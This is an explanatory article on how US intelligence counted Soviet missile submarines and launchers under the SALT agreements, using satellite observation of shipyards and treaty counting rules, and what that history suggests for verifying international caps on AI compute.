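# How SALT II Counted Hidden Missile Submarines, and What That Suggests for Verifying Caps on AI Compute

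## What did SALT II limit, and what would a cap on AI compute limit?

SALT II, named after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks that the United States and the Soviet Union opened in 1969, was a nuclear arms control treaty that the two countries signed in Vienna on 18 June 1979. It set equal ceilings on their long-range bombers and long-range missile launchers, including those on submarines, but gave neither side a right to inspect the other's forces. A compute cap, which remains a proposal, would be a binding limit on the computing power that countries or companies may hold or use for artificial intelligence. People who ask how such a cap could be enforced often start from nuclear weapons because, as Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, most of the world's attempts at ambitious verification of security agreements have concerned nuclear arms.

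### Submarines, launchers and warheads

A ballistic missile is a rocket that burns its fuel in the first minutes of flight and then coasts to its target. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is based on land and can fly more than 5,500 kilometres. A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) is fired from a vertical tube in a submarine's hull, usually underwater. That tube is the launcher, as the silo is for most ICBMs. In 1972, the United States had 41 modern missile submarines with 656 launchers, or 16 per submarine, according to the documents in the National Academies' *SALT I Interim Agreement*.

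SALT II counted launchers and set no total for missiles or warheads. This mattered because one missile could carry several warheads, each with its own target (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles, or MIRVs). The treaty allowed up to fourteen warheads on a submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM), so a submarine with sixteen tubes counted as sixteen launchers whether it carried 16 warheads or 224.

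Both powers valued these submarines because they expected them to survive a first strike, a surprise attack meant to destroy a country's nuclear weapons before it can use them. Unlike a silo, which an enemy can target because it doesn't move, a submarine on patrol is very hard to find. It could still fire back, so an attacker who knows this has less reason to strike. *Russia's Delta-Class Missile Submarines*, in The National Interest, recounts that Soviet leaders feared American superiority in numbers and accuracy would expose them to a first strike or to blackmail. Between 1972 and 1992 they built 43 submarines of the Delta class alone. Submarines are still hard to find, and new technology has not changed that much. In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez examined quantum sensors, space-based sensors, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only AI-assisted processing of passive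 sonar offers a real, though incremental, gain in detection.

This made submarines awkward to limit by treaty, because any counting method that revealed a submarine's position at sea would also have shown the other side where to aim.

### From the freeze of 1972 to the ceilings of 1979

President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev concluded the first round of talks in Moscow on 26 May 1972 by signing a treaty on missile defences and an Interim Agreement on offensive weapons. The Interim Agreement was essentially a freeze. Neither side would start new fixed ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972. The United States could have no more than 710 SLBM launchers on 44 modern submarines, and the Soviet Union no more than 950 on 62. Each side had to retire one older launcher for every SLBM launcher it added above its baseline, which was 656 for the United States and 740 for the Soviet Union.

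The freeze was deliberately unequal. The Defense Department's own history notes that it left the Soviet Union with more launchers, while the United States had more warheads, better accuracy and MIRV technology, none of which the agreement restricted. Many in Congress still objected to the unequal limits. *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)*, a summary from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, records a resolution of September 1972 that urged the president never again to accept lower limits than the Soviet ones. The Interim Agreement was due to lapse in October 1977, and shortly beforehand both governments announced that they would keep honouring it while they negotiated a successor.

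Talks on that successor had begun in November 1972. Two years later, at Vladivostok, President Ford and Brezhnev agreed on a framework that limited each side to 2,400 systems in total and 1,320 MIRVed systems. Settling the remaining details took until 1979, according to the chronology by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Negotiators disagreed over cruise missiles and over whether to count a new Soviet bomber, the Backfire. In March 1977 the Carter administration proposed much deeper cuts, which Moscow rejected as a departure from the Vladivostok agreement. The 1979 treaty kept the Vladivostok numbers but lowered the overall total after an initial period, and it added two sublimits.

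The table lists these ceilings beside the forces each government declared on the day they signed the treaty. The figures come from the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*. The totals in the first three rows are sums of the declared categories.

| What the two sides counted | Ceiling | United States, June 1979 | Soviet Union, June 1979 |
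|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers, SLBM launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400, then 2,250 from 1981 | 2,283 | 2,504 |
| Launchers of MIRVed missiles, plus bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 | 1,049 | 752 |
| Launchers of MIRVed missiles | 1,200 | 1,046 | 752 |
| Launchers of MIRVed ICBMs | 820 | 550 | 608 |
| SLBM launchers | no separate ceiling | 656 | 950 |

(The overall total also covered ballistic missiles carried by aircraft, of which neither side had any.)

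SALT II counted submarine launch tubes toward a common total and set no separate limit for submarines. A new submarine's tubes counted from the start of its sea trials. Each side could choose its own mix of launchers. A country that built all 820 of its permitted MIRVed ICBM launchers had room for 380 MIRVed launchers at sea, and one that built fewer on land could have more at sea.

To reach the ceiling of 2,250, the Soviet Union would have had to give up 254 launchers or bombers, and the United States 33. But the limits on MIRVed launchers were well above what either side had. President Reagan later made this his main complaint. In a statement (Reagan Library, 1986), he argued that the treaty had written an arms build-up into law, and said the number of Soviet ballistic missile warheads had grown from about 7,000 to more than 9,000 since 1979.

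The Senate never ratified SALT II, so the treaty never entered into force. Carter submitted it in June 1979, but on 3 January 1980 he asked for a delay because Soviet troops had invaded Afghanistan. The timetable for reductions, which was to run from entry into force, never became legally binding. Carter and Brezhnev each said he would keep to the treaty as long as the other did, and Reagan continued the policy in 1982. This political commitment had some practical effect, and in 1985 Reagan had a missile submarine, the *Sam Rayburn*, dismantled in the name of mutual restraint.

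On 27 May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would no longer base its forces on the SALT limits, and accused Moscow of encrypting missile test data and deploying a forbidden second new type of ICBM. (The State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260* confirms the date, though some chronologies give 26 May.) The treaty would already have expired on 31 December 1985. American forces stayed within the ceilings for another six months. The Los Angeles Times' *B-52 Deployment Breaks SALT Pact* reported that they passed the limit of 1,320 on 28 November 1986, when the 131st B-52 bomber equipped for cruise missiles landed at a base in Texas.

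### National technical means

The Interim Agreement and SALT II both relied on "national technical means of verification". The term means a state's own remote monitoring of another state without entering its territory, chiefly by satellite but also by radar and the interception of signals. It was something of a euphemism. *Arms control and satellites*, in The Space Review, describes how both governments had flown reconnaissance satellites for about a decade without discussing them in public. The first American series, CORONA, sent film back to Earth from August 1960. Its pictures covered huge areas and could show a submarine or a building but little detail. From 1963 a second series, GAMBIT, photographed selected sites much more closely. Analysts combined the pictures with telemetry, the data a missile transmits by radio during a test flight. By 1968 they felt able to state flatly that the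 Soviet Union had established no new ICBM complexes in the past year.

Washington had wanted more than this. From 1946 to 1970, writes the RAND Corporation analyst Robert Perry (1977), in *The Faces of Verification*, American negotiators insisted on some form of on-site inspection, and Soviet negotiators usually replied that inspection before general disarmament was an excuse for espionage. By July 1968 the American government was privately ready to do without inspectors, and in 1970 Moscow ruled them out unambiguously. Soviet officials also classed overflights by the American U-2 spy plane as espionage. Satellites and distant listening posts were what remained. (Perry doubts that the Americans would have gone through with inspections either, once they pictured Soviet officers walking from silo to silo and looking under the nose cones.)

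The two sides promised not to interfere with these tools or use deliberate concealment against them, but cameras still could not see through steel. Perry thought national technical means could confirm the number of launchers but could not distinguish a missile with several warheads from a similar one with a single warhead. Some of the officials who ran the satellites worried that the negotiators expected too much of the satellites. Launchers were a convenient unit partly because they were large, slow to build and visible from above at some point.

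### Chips, training runs and FLOP

An AI cap would limit compute, or computing power. Most of it comes from specialised chips that perform enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Companies install these chips by the thousand in data centres, which supply them with electricity, cooling and fast connections to one another. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model or substantially changes it, by repeatedly adjusting the model's internal numbers using examples. Afterwards, the same chips can run the finished model for its users.

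Computing work is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as a single addition or multiplication. The total for a training run is roughly the number of chips, times the operations each performs per second, times the number of seconds. For example, 10,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second would perform 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. Half as many chips could do the same work in 58 days. Limiting the stock of chips is therefore different from limiting the size of a training run, and a compute cap could do either.

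A cap also differs from a reporting threshold, although a regulator may express both in FLOP. A cap forbids activity above it, while a reporting threshold allows the activity but gives the developer duties, such as notifying an authority or testing the model. The European Union's AI Act, for example, attaches extra duties to models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Baker sketches an intermediate agreement, under which any training run with certain high-risk features, possibly including its size, would need advance approval from an independent safety auditor. The distinction matters for verification because a developer gains more by evading a cap than by keeping permitted activity secret, since it gets computing power that its rivals gave up.

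### The argument over caps

The case for a cap begins with specialised chips, which the largest AI models need in very large numbers. Chips are physical objects that someone must make, ship, house and power, while data and software can be copied in moments. A cap might slow the growth of dangerous abilities, such as cyberattack, and leave more time for safety work. It would have to be mutual to work, since no country or company likes to slow down alone. Baker argues that if the leading countries hold to common safety rules of any kind, developers who cut corners cannot overtake those who do not.

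Opponents reply that compute has too many uses. The chips that train a model with military uses can also train one for medicine or teaching, so a cap would give up some of those benefits to avert harms that many critics consider uncertain. It might also entrench the current leaders or give an advantage to countries that never signed, and checking compliance could expose trade secrets and military data. A technical objection is that developers need fewer operations to reach the same ability as methods improve, so a fixed number of FLOP restrains them less each year. Baker accepts that thresholds have this problem and would update them. Updating helps a good deal if the parties can agree on each new figure, but it doesn't address the lost benefits, which are a problem for any cap tight enough to matter. SALT II's limits also weakened over time, because the launcher totals were fixed while the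 number of warheads on the launchers grew.

It is less clear whether states would accept the necessary checks for AI than it was for missiles. In 2023, Baker judged that states were probably less willing to accept burdensome verification for AI than for nuclear weapons because they gave AI security a lower priority. Baker expected this difference to shrink if the dangers of AI became more pressing.

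In both cases the parties try to limit something they cannot watch directly. American satellites could not follow a Soviet submarine on patrol. A data centre stays in one place, where satellites can photograph it, but the photographs do not show how many chips are inside or whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Each superpower could accept the other's hidden submarines, because submarines that would survive an attack made attacking less tempting. A rival's hidden training run provides no similar reassurance, and may be what the cap is meant to prevent. Baker's qualified optimism about AI treaties therefore rests on mechanisms built into the chips and on inspectors who visit data centres to check them, which is far more access than either side had under SALT II.

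## How could missile submarines be counted when they could not be found at sea?

A missile submarine is hard to find only while it is on patrol. Its builders spend years assembling it in a shipyard, then launch it, finish it beside a quay and take it out for trials. Once in service, it returns to a base between patrols and occasionally to a yard for an overhaul and new reactor fuel. Satellites could photograph it at most of these stages, so American analysts could count the Soviet Union's missile submarines without knowing where the ones on patrol were.

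US intelligence could count missile submarines without finding them at sea by keeping a running total, adding each one that left a shipyard and subtracting each one that the Soviet navy dismantled. The President's Daily Brief (1975), the CIA's intelligence summary for the White House, contains an example from 27 August. The Soviet Union then apparently had 730 launchers that counted under the Interim Agreement of 1972. A submarine with 16 more had entered the water in May. If it had begun sea trials, as the CIA expected, the total would be 746, six above the Soviet baseline of 740, and Moscow would have to remove six older launchers in exchange. It had already removed four and seemed to be removing two more.

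The count was most certain for submarines already afloat. The table below shows figures from the CIA's *Status of Soviet Strategic Offensive Forces* (1975) for modern Soviet missile submarines on 1 February 1975. Yankee and Delta are Western names for the Soviet classes.

| Class | In service or overhaul | Fitting out | On the building ways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yankee | 34 | 0 | 0 | 34 |
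| Delta | 10 | 1 | 6–8 | 17–19 |
| Lengthened Delta | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| All modern classes | 44 | 1 | 14–16 | 59–61 |

The CIA gave exact numbers for everything in the water and a range for what was still on land. It also overestimated the number of launch tubes on the eight lengthened Deltas. The standard Delta had 12 tubes, and the CIA estimated that the longer hull would carry 18 or 20, for a total of 144 to 160 on the eight submarines. By August, when the first of them was on its trials, the President's Daily Brief gave the number as 16, for a total of 128. Three years earlier, even the size of the fleet in service had been uncertain. On 22 May 1972, four days before the Interim Agreement, the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Missile Launchers* (1972) estimated that 26 to 28 modern submarines were in service and 15 more were under construction.

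### Why both sides kept positions secret

To destroy missile submarines in a first strike, an attacker would need to know where nearly all of them were at about the same time. Knowing only how many there were did not help locate them, so each government could let the other learn the number.

In a special report on Soviet submarines, the CIA (1968) judged that new Soviet attack submarines might be able to find and destroy a few American missile submarines in narrow waters they often had to pass through, such as the Irish Sea. Requiring submarines to report their positions, or to surface for counting, would have exposed the whole American fleet to that danger. It would also have worked against the stated aims of the talks, because in the joint statement of principles that accompanied SALT II (reproduced by FAS), the two governments agreed to seek further measures against the risk of surprise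 attack.

Photographs of a base did give away the position of any submarine tied up there. But a submarine in port was exposed in any case, and the information was out of date once it sailed. In August 1982 a satellite even caught one on the surface of the White Sea, and analysts could only say that it was "probably" on sound trials, as NPIC's *Typhoon SSBN Underway in White Sea, USSR* (1982) records. (SSBN is the American navy's abbreviation for a nuclear-powered ballistic missile submarine, and NPIC is the National Photographic Interpretation Center, the office in Washington that studied satellite pictures.)

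The American and Soviet navies kept hunting each other's submarines. According to The Space Review's *Hunting Red October*, there was a good chance that an American attack submarine was listening nearby when a new Soviet missile submarine first put to sea. SALT II did not restrict this hunting, and its count did not depend on how well either navy did it.

### Five shipyards

Until 1961, American naval analysts' only photographs of Severodvinsk, the large submarine yard on the White Sea, were German aerial pictures from 1941 and 1943, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. In June 1961 a satellite took detailed new ones. Two decades later, NPIC was following individual submarines from steel plate to naval base.

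NPIC's *Soviet Submarine Construction Program During 1982* (1983) covers five yards, one at Severodvinsk, two in Leningrad, one at Gorkiy on the Volga and one at Komsomolsk in the Far East. They completed ten new submarines that year. Only two, a Typhoon and a smaller Delta III, carried ballistic missiles, and both came from Severodvinsk. The other eight were attack and cruise missile submarines, which did not count toward the launcher ceilings. Analysts had to follow them too, because Severodvinsk built Typhoons in the same hall as Oscars, a class of large cruise missile submarine. Komsomolsk, which had built Yankee and Delta ballistic missile submarines, could also have returned to building them.

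Satellites had a second chance to observe submarines built at inland yards when the submarines moved to other sites. Those from Gorkiy went by inland waterway to the Black Sea for finishing, and those from Komsomolsk went by river to a naval yard at Petrovka. Some left covered with canvas. NPIC recorded when each submarine disappeared from the building yard and when it appeared at its destination.

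### The first Typhoon

The Typhoon was the largest submarine ever built and had twenty missile tubes. Analysts found traces of the first one three years before they saw the submarine. In the autumn of 1977 they noticed steel deck plates with two and four large holes, which they took for parts of its missile compartment. The CIA's *Activity at Severodvinsk Shipyard Complex* (1980) reports that the plates went into the sandblasting building and later reappeared on a railway spur leading into construction hall 3.

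In September 1980 the submarine rolled out of that hall on rails, into a floating dock that lowered it into the water. It lay at a quay for months while workers fitted it out. The CIA's *Activity at Severodvinsk Shipyard Complex* (1982), which covers the last five months of 1981, describes the submarine going back into the dock for a hull inspection. Roof panels hid its propellers and rudders, but the missile tubes were open, and analysts could see the tops of work platforms inside them.

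Analysts also counted what they believed to be ballast cans, heavy cylinders for weighting the submarine, on the quay beside it. The count rose from three to five, then seven, then at least seventeen, and fell to one after the submarine left. The analysts concluded that the crew was preparing to fire a missile. At the end of the year a submarine, most probably the Typhoon, was at the missile-loading pier, and the first launch of its new missile at sea followed. By the end of 1982 the Typhoon had taken part in 16 such launches and had moved to its permanent base at Guba Litsa, an ice-free harbour.

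The declassified reports give different dates for the start of the submarine's sea trials. NPIC's review of 1982 dates it to that year. But the report on late 1981 records that the submarine had already returned from its fourth period of trials, and a later NPIC note implies that it first went out about eight months after its launch, or around May 1981. The earlier date is almost certainly right. Launch tubes counted from the start of sea trials, so misdating the start to 1982 would have left twenty launchers out of the total for months.

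In practice the United States seems to have worked from the earlier date. Analysts in 1981 were already looking for the older launchers that the Soviet navy had to give up in exchange. At a repair yard next to Severodvinsk, they watched workers cut the entire 16-tube missile section out of a Yankee and join the bow and stern back together. Four more tubes came out of an older submarine elsewhere, bringing the total to 20, the same number as on the Typhoon. This work took place in the open beside a basin, so dismantling a submarine was as easy to see as launching one.

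### Clues from launch equipment

Analysts could learn about a submarine still inside a hall from the preparations outside. At hall 1, where the Deltas were built, workers floated each new submarine off its trolleys by attaching large floats along both sides. Before the roll-out, they set out rows of supports for these floats in a pattern that differed from class to class. In November 1983 there were 14 supports on each side of the rails instead of the earlier 12, enough for two more floats, one on each side of the bow.

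From this, the CIA's *Modified Flotation Device Support Pattern at Severodvinsk Shipyard 402, USSR* (1983) predicted a modified Delta III or a successor to it. A heavier submarine could explain the new support pattern, since a new missile then in testing was probably heavier than the old one. So could a longer submarine, with room in the bow for better torpedo equipment or sonar. Neither explanation implied more launch tubes. The supports were good evidence that a different submarine would soon appear, but they did not show how many launchers it had.

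Launch cradles were a weaker clue. In 1982 workers at hall 2 finished an eighth cradle on a launchway where the most recent submarine, a small attack boat of the Alfa class, had needed only five. NPIC judged that work on Alfas, or perhaps on a successor, was probably continuing, but none came out that year.

Analysts sometimes drew evidence from what was missing. When a submarine appeared in the launch dock of hall 3 in September 1982, they could see only part of what might be a missile bay. But the hall had built only Oscars and Typhoons, and the dock floor had earlier been clear of the blocks that an Oscar needs under its hull. NPIC's *Rollout of Possible Typhoon, Unit 2* (1982) therefore called it a "possible" Typhoon. The annual review dropped the word "possible" and dated the roll-out to between 22 and 25 September.

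These methods also produced false alarms. Several times in early 1980, analysts thought a Delta III was about to be rolled out because workers had cleared snow from the rails or laid out cables, but the equipment was then moved away again. That spring the crew of the launch dock at hall 3 ran a test, and analysts expected to see the first Typhoon at last, but the submarine that came out was the first Oscar. The mistake did not last, because analysts could measure the hull and later saw a loading tray for cruise missiles on the quay.

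### Roofs, covers and cloud

At the end of 1982 NPIC reported four more Typhoons under construction in hall 3 and three more Delta IIIs in hall 1. It stated this as fact, but no camera had seen any of them. The Space Review describes how analysts reached such figures. They watched the storage yard outside fill with hull sections and other large parts, followed the parts indoors, and took it that the building bays were full when the flow stopped. This gave a fair idea of what was coming, but much less idea of when. Military Periscope's *TYPHOON-class SSBN* lists the next three launches as December 1983, February 1985 and December 1986. If all four submarines were in the hall in 1982, two of them were still about four years or more from the water. (The same list puts the second Typhoon's launch in April 1982, five months before satellites saw it leave the hall, so its dates need some care.)

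New construction could obstruct even this indirect view. In 1980, CIA analysts saw roof panels and a back wall going up over the platforms outside hall 3 where hull sections waited, and warned that they would soon have great difficulty measuring anything there. The two governments also disagreed about covers over hull sections.

Covers on finished submarines did less harm. When a Delta III left its hall in 1980, a cover over the missile compartment kept analysts from checking the number and size of its tubes. But analysts had seen workers uncover the previous Delta III during fitting-out, first the two forward tubes and then the whole compartment, shortly before the submarine left for trials. The cover delayed the count by some months.

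Clouds also blocked the view at times. The CIA's table of submarine movements at Severodvinsk in late 1981 is repeatedly marked "CC", for "cloud covered". A submarine that stays at a quay for months will still appear in a few clear pictures, but a short event such as a launch can easily happen between them.

### The third Typhoon

In late 1983, American intelligence agencies expected the third Typhoon to be launched the following summer. In December, an analyst at NPIC sent out a cable predicting an imminent launch instead. The Space Review, drawing on Jack O'Connor's history of the centre, identifies him only as Charlie, a former Navy chief petty officer known for his expertise and bad manners. The other agencies had sources besides photographs that pointed to the summer. Winter cloud then covered Severodvinsk.

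By 28 February 1984, analysts had largely worked out that the Typhoon at the Severodvinsk quay was a third submarine, rather than one of the first two back for repairs. NPIC's *Continued Evidence of Typhoon Unit 3* (1984) sets out their reasoning. Ice had closed in the Typhoon at the quay, so it could not have been coming and going. Every clear picture of Guba Litsa also showed a Typhoon there, and a naval report at the end of January described another at sea. The satellites must have photographed a little more than cloud for the analysts to get this far by February, although The Space Review says they photographed only cloud until April.

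The rescue fittings also suggested that the submarine at Severodvinsk was new. Shipyard workers had painted the fittings on the first two Typhoons white just before their sea trials, and those fittings had stayed white until snow covered them in late 1983. The fittings on the submarine at Severodvinsk were unpainted. The launch dock had also moved to the rails where analysts expected the third Typhoon to emerge. NPIC concluded that the submarine was new, but qualified its conclusion with "we believe".

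On 24 April, NPIC's *Typhoon SSBN* (1984) reported pictures, taken close together, that showed one Typhoon at the Severodvinsk quay and two at Guba Litsa. These confirmed that there was a third Typhoon without relying on evidence from paint or ice. In May, NPIC's *Typhoon Unit 3* (1984) dated the launch to December 1983, as Charlie had predicted. If Military Periscope's date of 17 December is right, confirmation took just over four months from the launch. The public learned later. In April 1984 a Pentagon report, which the newspaper article *Soviet 'super-sub' ready* summarises, listed one Typhoon in full service and a second nearly so, and said only that others were probably under construction.

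The delay did not affect the SALT II count, because the submarine's twenty tubes would not count until it left for its trials that summer. In May NPIC still expected several weeks of hull inspection before then. Had the treaty counted submarines from launch, the American count of Soviet launchers would have been twenty too low all winter. A rule based on the start of construction would have been worse, because construction began under a roof. American officials had considered such a rule in 1972, when they discussed tying the retirement of old Soviet launchers to the date the next submarine went "under construction", according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Verification Panel Meeting*.

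### Could the Soviet Union have built one in secret?

Bennett and Kupperman (1979) debated this point in the press, in *The Battle Over Verification*, while the Senate was considering SALT II. Paul Bennett of the Union of Concerned Scientists thought the Soviet Union had almost no chance of building illegal submarines undetected. Charles Kupperman of the Committee on the Present Danger, which opposed the treaty, replied that cameras cannot see into buildings, under canvas, or through bad weather. The records from Severodvinsk show that he was right about these limits. But a submarine must leave its building hall to be of use, and Bennett's conclusion required only that it then stay outside until a clear day.

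Thomas Milburn and Kenneth Watman made the case for the treaty more formally in *SALT II* (1979), a paper from Ohio State University's Mershon Center. They divided a new weapon's life after research into four stages: development, testing, production and deployment. Even if the United States had only a 50% chance of noticing a secret programme at each stage, they wrote, the chance of missing it at all four would be about 6% (0.5⁴). They rated the chance of a significant undetected increase in Soviet missile submarines as "nil".

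The multiplication is valid only if the four chances are independent. A hidden yard with its own hidden base would escape detection at several stages at once, making the true figure much higher than 0.06. Milburn and Watman also overstated how much was visible by writing that the Soviet Union built its submarines in the open. Their better argument is that the submarines were more than 300 feet long, the building yards were known, and every submarine eventually had to leave its yard by water. Anyone who wanted an extra fleet would have had to conceal it for years, both in the building halls and in harbour.

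Later evidence suggests that the count of Typhoons was accurate. In August 1986 the Los Angeles Times' *New Soviet Bomber Base Cited in Norwegian Report* put the number believed to exist at four, and Military Periscope lists four launched by then. For Soviet submarines as a whole, however, the U.S. Naval Institute notes that satellite photographs and secret papers from the Soviet General Staff still left doubts about exact numbers, building dates and design details. For decades Western analysts believed that the Soviet navy had lengthened some of its first nuclear submarines during overhauls, but there was actually just one longer submarine, which had a different reactor plant.

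In its *Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States* (1979), the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence was more guarded than the treaty's advocates. After reviewing the classified evidence, the committee found that the United States could monitor most of the counting provisions with high or high-moderate confidence under existing Soviet practices. It warned that confidence in the counts might fall if those practices changed, and that the treaty permitted some of these changes.

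## What counted as one launcher, and when did it enter and leave the total?

Two governments can study photographs of the same shipyard and still reach different totals if they have not agreed on what to count. SALT II set its counting rules in a few short articles and a longer set of agreed statements and common understandings, which Carter and Brezhnev signed along with the treaty. *SALT II Text* (1979) prints each statement beneath the article it explains. Most of the rules tied the count to an object or event that satellites and radars could detect, such as a missile's test flight or a submarine's first trip out of harbour. To get rules that could be checked this way, the negotiators gave up any total for missiles or warheads.

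American planning shifted from limits on missiles to limits on launchers in about 1966, according to Sidney Graybeal, who had represented the United States in talks on SALT I compliance. He recalled in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) that planners made the change because national technical means could monitor launchers more easily. A crew can store a missile in a shed or move it under a tarpaulin, whereas a launch tube is part of the submarine.

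### Which tubes counted

Every ballistic missile launcher on a nuclear-powered submarine counted, whatever the age of the missile. A launcher on a diesel submarine counted only if its missile was "modern", which usually meant that it was first flight-tested since 1965. For the Soviet Union, the word also covered any missile type found on nuclear submarines that had entered service since 1965. Launchers for older missiles on diesel submarines did not count, and the procedures for the Interim Agreement barred the Soviet navy from trading them in for new launchers.

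A tube counted whether or not it held a missile. The limits applied to launchers in service, in reserve, in storage and under repair, so a navy could not lower its total by putting a submarine in reserve or storage. Launchers used only for tests or training did not count, but neither side could increase their number by 15% or more.

American negotiators had earlier proposed a wider definition, which would have counted any device on a nuclear submarine that "can be used for" launching a ballistic missile. Their proposal appears in *Joint Draft Text Modifications Required to Codify Agreed Provisions*, an American paper with the working text of November 1975. The final treaty refers to launchers installed on submarines, which leaves less room for argument about what a device could do.

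The main omission from the total was spare missiles. On land, the two sides agreed to keep no more ICBMs in launcher areas than normal operations required, to store no extra missiles at launch sites, and to develop no system for reloading launchers quickly. These rules did not apply at sea, so a navy could own twice as many missiles as it had tubes without breaking the treaty. To load the spares, it would have had to bring a submarine back to a pier, in view of satellites and within reach of an enemy. A missile in a warehouse was therefore much less useful than another loaded tube. Still, nobody could work out how many missiles a side had from its number of launchers.

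### Other vessels, the seabed and mobile launchers

A limit on submarines alone would have encouraged both navies to put missiles elsewhere. Article IX therefore prohibited ballistic missiles with a range of more than 600 kilometres on any vessel other than a submarine, although ships could still carry them as cargo. It also prohibited launchers for ballistic or cruise missiles on the ocean floor and the beds of lakes and rivers, including mobile launchers that move along the bottom.

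These bans were easier to verify than the ceilings. One clear photograph of a long-range missile launcher on a surface ship would prove a violation, but proving that a country had exceeded a ceiling required the other side to count everything the ceiling covered.

Mobile launchers on land were harder to deal with because they move as submarines do but don't need a shipyard or harbour where a satellite could count them. In the 1975 working paper, the Americans were willing to permit and count mobile ICBMs after a delay. The final agreement postponed the problem through a protocol, shorter-lived than the treaty, that barred both sides from deploying mobile ICBM launchers or testing ICBMs from them. After the protocol expired, such launchers would count toward the total unless the two governments agreed to keep them out of service. The treaty banned mobile launchers for the heaviest ICBMs for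 its full term.

### The type rule for MIRVed missiles

A launcher of MIRVed missiles counted toward the overall total and toward the lower ceilings of 1,320 and 1,200. Cameras could not show the warheads inside a missile, so the negotiators based the count for these lower ceilings on flight tests, which each side could follow by radar and telemetry. If a country had ever tested a type of missile with two or more independently targetable warheads, every missile of that type counted as MIRVed, even one that carried a single warhead. If a launcher had ever contained or fired such a missile, every launcher of the same type counted as MIRVed.

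The agreed statements list the submarine missiles that fell under the rule in June 1979: the American Poseidon C-3 and Trident C-4, and the Soviet RSM-50, known in the West as the SS-N-18. The Soviet Union had tested the RSM-50 both with one warhead and with several, so a submarine with sixteen single-warhead RSM-50s would still have counted as sixteen launchers toward the limit of 1,200. The rule deliberately overcounted, and a country that wanted a missile to count as having one warhead had to use a type it had never tested with more.

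The rule depended on what "type" meant, however, and the two sides could disagree about whether two launchers were of the same type. The negotiators avoided this problem around Derazhnya and Pervomaysk in the Soviet Union by counting every ICBM launcher in those two areas as MIRVed, whatever it held.

The American side had proposed a simpler test for submarines in the 1975 draft. Once any submarine of a class carried a MIRVed missile, all launchers on all submarines of that class would count as MIRVed. Analysts could have applied this rule after a single sighting. The Soviet delegation, on instructions from Moscow, rejected the rule and the rest of an American protocol on verifying MIRVs.

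The final rule depended on the type of launcher, not the class of submarine, so two submarines with similar hulls might count differently. The negotiators therefore required submarines with MIRVed missiles to differ from those without them in "externally observable design features". But neither side had to change a building programme already under way when the treaty was signed. This exempted the Typhoon, although its size made it unlikely to be mistaken for another class.

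Bombers had to meet a stricter standard than submarines, for which any visible design feature was enough, even one unrelated to launching missiles. A visible difference on an aircraft usually had to be related to its function, so that it indicated whether the aircraft could perform a heavy bomber's mission. The Soviet Union promised that, within six months of the treaty's entry into force, it would add such differences to 31 tanker aircraft, which shared the design of its Myasishchev bombers.

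### Fourteen warheads at most

Counting a launcher as MIRVed did not show how many warheads its missile carried. The maximum for submarine missiles was fourteen warheads, the most that either side had tested on one by 1 May 1979, which was on the Poseidon. The Trident C-4 and the RSM-50 had each flown with up to seven.

The treaty restricted submarine missiles less than ICBMs. It froze each existing type of ICBM at the highest number of warheads already tested on that type, and it allowed each side only one new type of ICBM. Neither restriction applied to submarine missiles. The Soviet Union could lawfully have tested and deployed the RSM-50 with fourteen warheads if the missile had been able to carry them. It could also introduce new submarine missiles, as long as neither their weight nor their payload exceeded that of the heaviest light ICBM then deployed.

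The 144 sea-based MIRVed launchers that the Soviet Union declared in June 1979 could therefore have carried 1,008 warheads with seven on each missile, or 2,016 with fourteen.

Each side could check the maximum only by watching test flights. To prevent a country from practising with more warheads than it admitted to, the agreed statements counted every manoeuvre for aiming and releasing a warhead, even if the missile released none. But a test did not show how many warheads a country later deployed on the missile. The United States had tested its Minuteman III, a land-based missile, with seven warheads but deployed it with no more than three, and it promised not to exceed three while the treaty lasted. The Soviet Union could not verify that promise by satellite, and only later treaties allowed inspectors to look at warheads.

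### Joining the count at sea trials

A new submarine's launchers joined the count on the day its sea trials began. The Standing Consultative Commission (1974), a US-Soviet body that dealt with compliance questions and dismantling procedures, had already defined that day for the Interim Agreement. It was the day the submarine first operated under its own power away from the harbour or port where it was built or fitted out, so a launch into a floating dock or a tow to another yard for finishing did not start the count.

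Other weapons counted earlier. A new heavy bomber counted once it left its assembly plant. A silo being converted to take MIRVed missiles counted as MIRVed as soon as the work gave a definite sign of the conversion. A submarine undergoing the same conversion counted as MIRVed only when it next went to sea. Here too, the 1975 American draft would have counted all the launchers in a class as MIRVed once the first converted submarine sailed, but the final treaty dealt with each submarine separately.

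Counting launchers only once a submarine began sea trials suited the observers, but it allowed each side to have many unfinished launchers that did not yet count. The four Typhoons and three Delta IIIs that NPIC judged to be in the halls at Severodvinsk at the end of 1982 would have had 128 tubes in total. A country preparing to abandon the treaty could have held such submarines back and then sent several to sea in quick succession.

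To address this danger, each country promised in Article IV to have no more weapons under construction than was consistent with a "normal construction schedule". The negotiators defined "normal" by each country's own past or present practice and gave no figure. The promise might have exposed a sudden shipyard expansion, but it did little to restrain a country that had always built many submarines at once.

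### Leaving the count by dismantling

A launcher remained in the count until its owner dismantled or destroyed it, or removed it by another agreed procedure, even if its submarine was already out of service. SALT II left the details to the Standing Consultative Commission, which had worked out procedures for the Interim Agreement five years earlier.

The commission finished those procedures overnight. At half past ten on the night of 18 June 1974, the Soviet delegation in Geneva telephoned Graybeal, then the American commissioner, with news from Moscow that settled the remaining disagreement, over which shipyards could do the work. The two commissioners initialled the documents in the early hours. They planned to leave the time of the meeting out of their press statements to avoid speculation.

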